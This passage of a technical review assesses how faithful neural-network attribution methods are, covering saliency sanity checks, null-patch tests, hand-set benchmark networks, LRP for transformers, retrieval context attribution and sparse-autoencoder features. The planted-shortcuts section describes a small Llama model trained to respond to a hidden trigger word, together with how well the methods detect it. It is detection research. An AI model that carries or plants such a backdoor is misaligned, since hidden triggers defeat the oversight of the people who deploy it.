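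To measure the effect, the researchers replaced the credit at an upper layer with two sets of random numbers, without changing the network. They passed each set back through the network and compared the resulting maps. For nearly all the modified rules, the cosine similarity reached at least 0.99, where 1 means the same pattern. The exceptions were DeepLIFT and LRP-ε, which is equivalent to Gradient×Input in a ReLU network. DeepLIFT avoids this convergence by letting positive and negative credit mix. When the researchers removed the mixing, it converged like the others.

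Few people had noticed, partly because images in the standard datasets usually contain a single object, so a map that doesn't depend on the class still highlights the right thing. In 2026, Sarpong and Commey still give guided backpropagation as their example of a sanity-check failure. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) interprets these maps more charitably, as showing what input information the network uses instead of scoring the inputs. This could explain why such methods have helped find spurious correlations despite failing the test, but it also means their output is not an attribution in the usual sense.

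### Objections to the randomisation test

A trained network and a random one can have the same map for good reason. On MNIST, the digit is the only thing in the image, so highlighting it may be right for both. Yona and Greenfeld (2021) therefore designed tasks where the two maps should differ, in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. In one task, each image combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted both halves for a random network but only the espresso for the trained one.

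Yona and Greenfeld show example maps without similarity scores, so the size of the effect is unclear. Their result is also compatible with the theory of Nie and colleagues. A network trained on this task may learn to filter out baboons in its early layers, and guided backpropagation would then leave them out of the map. The map would depend on the network, but not necessarily on the class being explained.

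The similarity measure causes another problem. Many randomisation tests use SSIM, which compares two images patch by patch and includes the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C),

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of the two patches, σ_AB is their covariance and C is a small constant. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, point out that two maps of independent random noise have zero covariance, so this factor is close to zero. A "method" that printed random dots and never looked at the network would get one of the best possible scores. Plain gradients in deep ReLU networks resemble noise, which probably helps them on this test.

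Binder and colleagues also object to starting the randomization at the output. The lower layers stay intact for most of the test, and if they don't respond to a patch of smooth lake, the layers above can't either. A faithful map should therefore give the lake no credit before or after the randomization. Strongly active neurons also tend to stay influential. Suppose two equally large groups of neurons connect to a neuron above with random weights, and activations are at least ten times as strong in the first group. When the first group's total contribution is positive, Binder and colleagues' theorem implies that the second group matches it at most about 3% of the time.

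Randomising a single layer barely changes the output of some networks. ResNets, for example, have skip connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer unaltered. After one layer of a ResNet-34 was randomised, the class scores stayed strongly correlated with the original ones, so a faithful explanation should have stayed similar too.

They also blurred the highest-scoring regions and measured the fall in the output, and report that guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP clearly beat the gradient and IG. This result is less convincing, because deletion-type tests can reward maps that ignore the class, as Kavak and Wachinger's benchmark showed when deconvolution scored well on deletion. Several of the researchers who ran the blurring test had also helped to introduce LRP.

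They recommend using randomisation as a yes-or-no test, not to rank the methods that pass. They suggest revisions, such as ignoring inputs to which the lower layers don't respond, leaving out credit that travels through skip connections, or randomising from the input upwards, but admit that the first two are hard to define in general. The test of Sixt and colleagues avoids part of the problem because it randomises the credit and leaves the network unchanged.

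The original procedure is still used. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) randomises layers from the output down, measures similarity with two kinds of correlation, and interprets low correlations as evidence that the highlighted regions are the ones the model uses. That conclusion goes too far, because a map of random dots would also pass the test.

### Regions that cannot matter

The DiFull test guarantees that parts of an image are irrelevant by wiring the network so that they can't affect the output. Any credit they receive is therefore an error. For some methods, the result follows from the formula. The gradient is zero in a disconnected region, so IG is zero there too. Masking the region doesn't change the output, so occlusion and fixed-baseline Shapley scores are also zero. Grad-CAM scores aren't guaranteed to be zero there, because Grad-CAM applies each feature map's average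 gradient at every position.

In *Do Explanations Explain?*, Khakzar, Khorsandi and colleagues use an ordinary ImageNet network but construct the input. They start with random noise and optimise the pixels in two small patches. The first patch raises the score of class A. The second raises the score of class B, but adding or removing it should not change the score of A, whether or not the first patch is present. An explanation of A should therefore give this null patch no credit.

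They generated 1,000 such images and tested nine methods. Two of these search for a small region that preserves the prediction: Extremal Perturbation masks the image, and IBA adds noise to internal features. The table also covers three related tests:

- **Two classes:** the image has a patch for each of two classes, and the measure is how much the two classes' maps overlap.
- **One class:** the image has a patch for A only, and the measure is how closely the patch's credit for B follows its credit for A.
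- **Redundant:** either of two patches is enough for the full output, and the measure is the correlation between their credits.

| Method | Null patch (low is good) | Two classes (low is good) | One class (low is good) | Redundant (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremal Perturbation | **0.05** | **0.04** | 0.76 | −0.68 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.14 | 0.18 | **0.05** | 0.24 |
| IBA | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.30 | −0.22 |
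| Grad-CAM++ | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.85 | −0.57 |
| IG | 0.53 | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.21 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.98 | **0.70** |
| Gradient | 0.84 | 0.47 | 0.68 | 0.31 |
| FullGrad | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.95 | −0.13 |
| Deep SHAP | 1.03 | 0.51 | 0.93 | 0.22 |

As the other columns show, guided backpropagation gives credit to nearly everything. It scores best in the last column only because this includes both redundant patches.

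IG does poorly even though it satisfies the null-input axiom. Fully adding or removing the patches has no effect on the output, but IG also evaluates the network at points in between. Suppose f = x₁ + 6x₁x₂(1 − x₂), the input is (1, 1) and the baseline is (0, 0). Switching x₂ on or off never changes the output, so its Shapley value is 0. But x₂ does affect the output along the straight line from the baseline to the input, and IG gives x₁ a score of 2 and x₂ a score of −1. This breaks no axiom, but the score for x₂ would mislead anyone who wanted to know what happens when x₂ is removed.

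The patches are also only approximately null. Khakzar and colleagues report that removing a patch that should have had no effect changed the output by about 7% on average. The images are also very different from photographs, because they consist of noise with two artificial patches. They reply that an attribution method should work for any input. That is a fair reason to test the methods' definitions on such images, but the test doesn't show how large the errors are on ordinary ones.

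### Networks with hand-set weights

In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) set the weights of small networks by hand so that each behaves in one known way. In the cancellation network, one input switches off the effect of another. In the interaction network, one input changes another's weight, as when salary counts for more in one age group than in another. The benchmark supplies "correct" scores and measures each method's mean squared error against them. The researchers also trained ordinary networks on the same data.

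| Method | Cancellation, hand-set | Cancellation, trained | Interaction, hand-set | AND, hand-set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient×Input | 0.175 | 0.108 | 0 | 0.094 |
| IG | 0.175 | 0.060 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.175 | 0.061 | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley value, sampled | 0.055 | 0.068 | 0.073 | 0.010 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.470 | 0.574 | 0.128 | 0.355 |
| LIME | 0.179 | 0.253 | 0.099 | 0.064 |

These errors depend on how the benchmark divides joint effects. Suppose the output is x when c = 0 and 3x when c = 1, and both inputs are 1. The benchmark removes x first and c second, so its correct scores are 3 for x and 0 for c. The Shapley value divides the joint effect of 2 equally, giving 2 to x and 1 to c, which the benchmark counts as an error. For the AND network, however, the benchmark's correct scores are equal shares.

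IG's perfect score on the interaction network also depends on how the network computes its outputs. The formula x(1 + 2c) gives the right outputs for c = 0 and c = 1, but IG assigns 2 to x and 1 to c. A network that computes 3x − ReLU(3x − 100c) + ReLU(x − 100c) has the same outputs in the relevant range, but IG assigns 3 to x and 0 to c, as the benchmark requires. The data contain no values of c between 0 and 1, so both versions fit the task equally well.

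Suppose x adds 1 to the output of the cancellation network unless c cancels it, so that the output is 0 when both are present. The correct scores are 1 for x and −1 for c. The Shapley scores are ½ and −½, and the gradient methods give 0 to both because the cancellation blocks the gradient. The Shapley value's equal split therefore has a quarter of the gradient methods' squared error, or about 0.044, which accounts for most of the 0.055 in the table. The gradient methods' mistake is more serious because they miss both effects completely. In the trained network, however, IG's error is two-thirds lower and slightly below the Shapley value's. Lee and colleagues suspect that training spreads the cancellation over several neurons, so that fewer gradients are blocked.

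KernelSHAP's large errors are weak evidence about the Shapley value itself, because they more likely come from poor estimation than from the linear model that Lee and colleagues blame. With enough samples, that model gives exact Shapley values for any function, and direct sampling of the same values had a much smaller error.

One of the benchmark's tests is meant to check that methods give credit to an input whose value of 0 matters, such as a heart rate of 0. It can't check this, because the formula for the correct score compares the input with 0, so the correct score for a heart rate of 0 is always 0. Another test helped the researchers find a misplaced step in Captum, a popular software library. DeepLIFT had an error of 62.9 on inputs that could not affect the predicted probabilities, and correcting the step reduced the error to 0.

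### Planted shortcuts

The same benchmark trains image classifiers to recognise shapes on textured backgrounds. In the balanced version, every shape appears equally often on every background. In the unbalanced version, the background helps predict the shape, so the network can use it as a shortcut. For a convolutional network, IG placed 95% of its credit on the shape in the balanced version and 53% in the unbalanced one. DeepLIFT and Gradient×Input had similar results, so all three would have alerted a developer to the shortcut.

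For a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, IG assigned only 68% of the credit to the shape even with balanced data. The transformer may have used the background, or the scores may have been wrong. The experiment can't show which, because the researchers controlled the data but not what the network learned from it.

A planted word in text raises the same difficulty. Lee and colleagues trained two versions of a small Llama language model to answer with a fixed symbol whenever the prompt contained the word "Bumfuzzle", and both did so every time. The benchmark measures how much of the credit goes to that word.

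| Method | Lighter training | Heavier training |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.08 | 1.00 |
| Shapley value, sampled | 0.06 | 0.67 |
| LIME | 0.02 | 0.37 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.01 | 0.14 |
| IG | −0.01 | 0.04 |

The methods rank almost identically in both versions, but a developer would probably have missed the trigger in the first. The heavier training also weakened the model's general abilities, and its accuracy on maths problems fell to 8%, compared with about 50% for the original model. Occlusion has an advantage here because a single word is enough to cause the response, so removing that word is the right test.

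### Did the fair methods do better?

Methods that satisfy the fairness rules do not consistently do better in these tests. The principles of Deng and colleagues predict some of the results for the backward rules. Deep Taylor and LRP-αβ give credit to uninvolved inputs and lose information from the later layers, while DeepLIFT, which satisfies the principles within a layer, keeps that information. But Deep SHAP also satisfies the principles within a layer, and it gave null patches more credit than any other method. The plain gradient passes the randomisation test although it is not complete. On null patches, IG did better than the gradient but much worse than Grad-CAM and Extremal Perturbation, neither of which divides the output among the pixels.

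A failure is the strongest evidence against a method when no choice of baseline or way of dividing credit could explain it. If a map stays the same after the last layer is randomised and the prediction changes, it can't explain why the network chose one class over another. IG's credit for null patches is weaker evidence, because it partly reflects how the network responds to values between absent and present. Successes are harder to generalise from. Grad-CAM was among the best at ignoring null patches, but its formula allows it to credit a region that has no connection to the output.

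## How well do attributions work on language models?

The planted-word test had a short prompt and a fixed one-symbol answer, so it was clear what to remove and what to explain. In ordinary use, a model may read thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words) and write several paragraphs. To attribute such an answer, someone has to decide how to remove a token, which number to explain, and how many times to run the model.

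### Choices that text forces

A language model turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. Gradient methods score each number and add up the scores to get the token's score. No embedding naturally represents a missing token, so researchers use different stand-ins. *DMDIntel* (2026) replaces tokens with whitespace, and *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) sets their embeddings to zero. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, instead stop the model from attending to the removed tokens. Deleting tokens shifts all later tokens and can join words that don't belong together.

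The output is a sequence, and the usual way to reduce it to one number is the log-probability of the whole response Y given the prompt X:

log p(Y | X) = Σ log p(yᵢ | X, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁).

Each term is conditional on the earlier generated tokens. Suppose a model works out that 12 × 4 = 48 and then writes "The answer is 48". Removing the 12 from the prompt may hardly affect the last sentence, because the model can copy the 48 from its own working. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) therefore traces credit from the answer through the generated tokens back to the prompt. On perturbation tests, this did better than scoring each generated token separately, by an average of 11% on the MorehopQA and Facts datasets and 16% on maths problems.

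Compute is the other constraint. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied agent tasks whose prompts averaged 12,374 tokens. For a prompt of that length, occluding each token in turn would take more than 12,000 runs of the model, and computing exact Shapley values would take 2¹²³⁷⁴.

### Passing credit back through attention

Backward propagation needs only about one backward pass, however long the prompt is. But the older LRP rules don't cover every step in a transformer, the usual language model architecture. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) explains that steps that multiply activations together or normalise them need new rules.

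The main step where credit must be divided is attention, which multiplies attention weights (how much each token reads from the others) by value vectors (what it reads). CP-LRP, from 2022, treats the attention weights as fixed and passes all the credit to the values. AttnLRP, from 2024, splits the credit equally between the weights and the values.

Halving matches the Shapley value for a product of two inputs, but not for longer products. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows this with x₁x₂x₃ at (2, 3, 4), where the output is 24. The table adds the Shapley value for a baseline of zero.

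| Rule | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halving, computed as (x₁x₂)x₃ | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Halving, computed as x₁(x₂x₃) | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Shapley value | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Occlusion | 24 | 24 | 24 |

AttnLRP breaks implementation invariance, as the original LRP does. You et al. found the same problem in small attention models trained on handwritten digits, where regrouping the multiplications changed the attribution scores without changing the function the model computed.

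You et al. also compared CP-LRP and AttnLRP on BERT classifiers of film reviews, using occlusion as the reference. CP-LRP's scores correlated better with occlusion, although AttnLRP does better on insertion and deletion tests. Occlusion counts every joint effect in full for each token involved, so matching it doesn't show that a method divides credit well. CP-LRP also gives a word in the question no credit for directing the model's attention to a name in the text.

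Tan and colleagues used AttnLRP to study mistakes. They explained the logit of the wrong token minus the logit of a correct alternative, so anything that raises both equally cancels out. Four language models proposed the earliest wrong token in each response, and people checked the proposals. The model had to continue correctly after the alternative was substituted, and the logit difference had to exceed 1, meaning the model gave the wrong token at least 2.7 times the probability of the alternative.

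About a fifth of the 926 failures met these conditions, with the share ranging from 17% to 41% depending on the benchmark. Tan and colleagues found the scores informative for some but not all of these failures. Failures with one decisive token are probably easier to explain than the rest, so the method's success rate on all failures is likely to be lower.

### Removing passages from the context

Many language-model applications retrieve documents and add them to the prompt. A user may then want to know which passage led to a statement, which leaves far fewer units to score than individual tokens. *ContextCite* (2024) fits a simple surrogate model, much as LIME does. *AttriBoT* (2024) describes the procedure:

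1. Divide the context into sources, such as sentences.
2. Make many copies of the context, keeping each source with probability p.
3. For each copy, record the log-odds that the model gives to its original response.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts the log-odds from the sources present, with a penalty that pushes small coefficients to zero.
5. Use the coefficients as scores.

With p = ½, enough copies and no penalty, these scores would be Banzhaf values, although *AttriBoT* describes them as approximating occlusion. Banzhaf values can be very different from occlusion scores. Suppose two passages both contain the answer, and either is enough to raise the output from 0 to 1. Occlusion gives both 0, because the output stays at 1 when only one is removed, while the Banzhaf value gives each ½. Retrieved documents often repeat each other, so the Banzhaf value seems more useful for finding sources.

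The penalty reduces the number of runs needed when only a few sources matter, but each new response still requires a new surrogate. Cohen-Wang and colleagues avoid this with AT2, which learns how much to rely on each of the model's attention heads, the units that each compute their own attention weights. A source's score is the sum of its attention weights over all heads, each multiplied by that head's learned coefficient. Training uses 2,000 examples with 32 random removals each, or about 64,000 runs of the model. After that, an explanation takes less than half the time of one run, compared with at least 32 runs for a separate surrogate of similar quality. Including training, AT2 therefore takes less compute than separate surrogates after about 2,000 explanations.

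One test of AT2 measured how far the response's log-probability fell after removing the five highest-scoring sources. The other measured the rank correlation between predicted and actual probabilities under random removals. On Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini, AT2 did about as well as separate surrogates that used many removals. It also worked on the written reasoning of a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. Averaging the attention weights did badly on Phi-3.5-mini. These results are good evidence that AT2 predicts the effects of removals on new examples, but it learned from the same kind of random removals that the second test uses. More independent evidence comes from HotpotQA, a dataset where most of the supplied passages are distractors. Keeping only the passages AT2 ranked highest improved the model's answers there.

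Other methods reduce computation without this training. *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization* (Pan, Murugesan and colleagues, 2025) uses earlier results to choose each removal and needs up to 30% fewer runs. *Attributing Response to Context* (2025) measures how much the model's output probabilities change. It reports running up to three times as fast as *ContextCite*, with average accuracy more than 10% higher. Using a smaller model as a stand-in also saves computation, but *AttriBoT* found that smaller stand-ins gave less faithful scores.

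A passage can also support a statement without having influenced it, because the model may have learned the fact in training. *Training a Utility-based Retriever Through Shared Context Attribution for Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (2025) tests its surrogate by using it to rank ten passages, some correct and the rest noise, and the surrogate beats other attribution methods by over 20%. This shows that the scores identify relevant passages, but a faithful score would be zero for a relevant passage that had no effect on the output.

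### Comparing token scores fairly

Most papers that introduce a method for scoring tokens report tests in which that method performs best. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026), whose method adds second derivatives to capture some joint effects, reports the best results on all five of its additional faithfulness metrics. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) evaluates its methods with infidelity, deletion, comprehensiveness and sufficiency on six models but only seven prompts.

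These comparisons can mislead because some tests keep a fraction of each token's embedding in proportion to its score. Such a test keeps most of the text for a method that gives every token 0.9 and removes most of it for a method that gives every token 0.1, although neither method ranks any token above another. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) rescales the scores so that every method keeps the same expected amount. The methods still differed in kind after rescaling. Some found a small set of tokens that was enough to preserve the output, some found broad evidence whose removal damaged the output, and others spread their scores over nearly all the tokens.

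*DMDIntel* reports a similar difference on HateXplain, a hate-speech dataset. Removing the tokens that IG ranked highest greatly reduced accuracy, but those tokens were often just a few toxic words. *DMDIntel* counts the missing context words against IG. However, if the classifier relies on just a few toxic words, IG's narrow explanation is faithful.

### Training a model to be explained

All these removal tests can run a model on text unlike anything it met in training. In August 2026, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* proposed solving this during training, and made the solution part of its definition of faithfulness. An attribution is faithful for a given set of interventions, such as masking a token, if it meets two conditions:

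- **Agreement.** The scores predict how each intervention changes the output, within a stated tolerance.
- **Validity.** The model's training prepared it for interventions of this kind.

The paper introduces Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. During training, a mask symbol replaces random tokens and the model learns to restore them. The model is therefore used to seeing the mask in place of a missing token, and its token scores are IG scores with the mask's embedding as the baseline.

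Steerling-8B also has a concept module just before its output layer. The module splits the model's internal state into named concepts, unnamed concepts and a remainder. An automatic system labelled the training text with more than 33,000 concepts, and training rewards the model for detecting them. The unnamed concepts learn to reconstruct whatever the named ones leave out, with a penalty for overlap. Because the output layer is linear, every logit is exactly the sum of the three parts:

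logit = named concepts + unnamed concepts + remainder.

Removing a concept at this point changes the logit by exactly the concept's contribution, so agreement is perfect for this intervention.

The model trained on 1.2 trillion tokens, then on another 150 billion with more maths and code. It averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks, compared with 57.8% for six open models of similar size that used 2 to 16 times as much computation. The gap was wider after instruction tuning, when the model averaged 33.6% on six benchmarks, compared with 45.4% for five other models. In smaller models, adding the concept module had a roughly fixed effect on how performance improved with computation, and interpretability measures improved as computation increased.

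Concepts accounted for 85.1% of the output after the first stage of training, 87.6% after the second and 89.3% after instruction tuning. But these figures include the unnamed concepts, so they don't show how much of an output a person could understand. Removing the remainder from the design would raise the figure to 100% automatically.

The clearest support for the validity condition comes from steering, adding a concept's direction to the model's internal state to make the model write about that concept. After the first stage of training, steering damaged fluency, and roughly a third of concepts never activated at any strength. The researchers concluded that training had not included such changes, so they added four short training phases that did. These phases raised fluency under steering from 0.99 to 1.14 on a scale from 0 to 2, but raised the presence of the target concept only from 1.21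 to 1.24.

The case for the token scores is weaker. The paper defines a token's attribution as the change in the output when the mask replaces that token alone. This is occlusion, but the paper computes IG, which divides joint effects differently, and a trained baseline doesn't remove this difference. IG also runs the model on blends of a word and the mask, although training used only whole words and whole masks. The paper's four interpretability metrics all concern concepts, so they can't show whether the token scores predict the effects of masking.

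### Features inside the network

Attribution can also treat a network's internal features as inputs. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's internal state as a combination of a few directions from a large collection. Each direction is a feature, and ideally it represents something a person would recognise. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, tested whether SHAP scores for such features predict what happens when someone changes them. Their main experiment had four steps:

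1. Run sentences from film reviews through GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019, and convert its state at the last token of layer 7 into 32,768 features.
2. Train a separate classifier, called a probe, to predict from the features whether a review is positive.
3. Use SHAP to score each feature's share in the probe's output, and average the scores over the sentences.
4. Increase one feature at a time inside GPT-2, and record the change in the logit of "wonderful" minus the logit of "awful".

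They compared the scores with these steering effects for 116 features that were active in at least 5% of sentences and had a non-zero weight in a linear probe. The table shows the rank correlations for that probe and for a small neural network.

| Probe and score | Size of effect | Direction of effect |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, SHAP (same as IG and Gradient×Input) | 0.256 | −0.054 |
| Linear, probe weight | 0.096 | 0.410 |
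| Neural network, SHAP | 0.279 | −0.157 |
| Neural network, IG | 0.278 | −0.046 |
| Neural network, Gradient×Input | 0.197 | −0.031 |

SHAP scores modestly predicted the size of the steering effects, but none of their correlations with the direction of the effects was statistically significant. For the neural network, scores from the three attribution methods correlated much more strongly with one another (0.42 to 0.80) than with the steering effects.

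The result for direction is probably due more to averaging than to SHAP itself. With a linear probe, a feature's average score is its weight times the difference between its average activity in the explained sentences and in the background sentences. Both sets are random samples of the same reviews, so this difference should be close to zero and its sign largely random. Steering always increases the feature, so the sign of the weight is a better predictor of the effect's direction, as the correlation of 0.410 suggests. SHAP scores for individual sentences avoid this problem, but among active features they still only weakly predicted the direction of the effect of removing a feature, with average correlations of 0.144 for the linear probe and 0.094 for the neural network.

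The scores also explain the probe, while the effects are measured in GPT-2. Xie and Al-Moubayed chose this design to find out whether the features matter to the language model. But the probe may combine features differently from GPT-2, so even a perfect explanation of the probe might not match those effects. When they repeated the experiment with ten random sets of 20 features, no single correlation remained significant after correction for the number of tests. All the results come from one small model, one layer and one task.

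Another test used sentences whose sentiment had a known cause. When the researchers added a phrase such as "it was wonderful" to a neutral sentence, SHAP distinguished the features that changed from random other features with a score of 0.79, where 0.5 is chance. When they deleted the only sentiment word from a sentence, the score was 0.52. They suggest that a deletion spreads small changes over many features. Position may also matter, because the added phrase is always next to the last token, where the researchers read the features, while a deleted word can be anywhere in the sentence.
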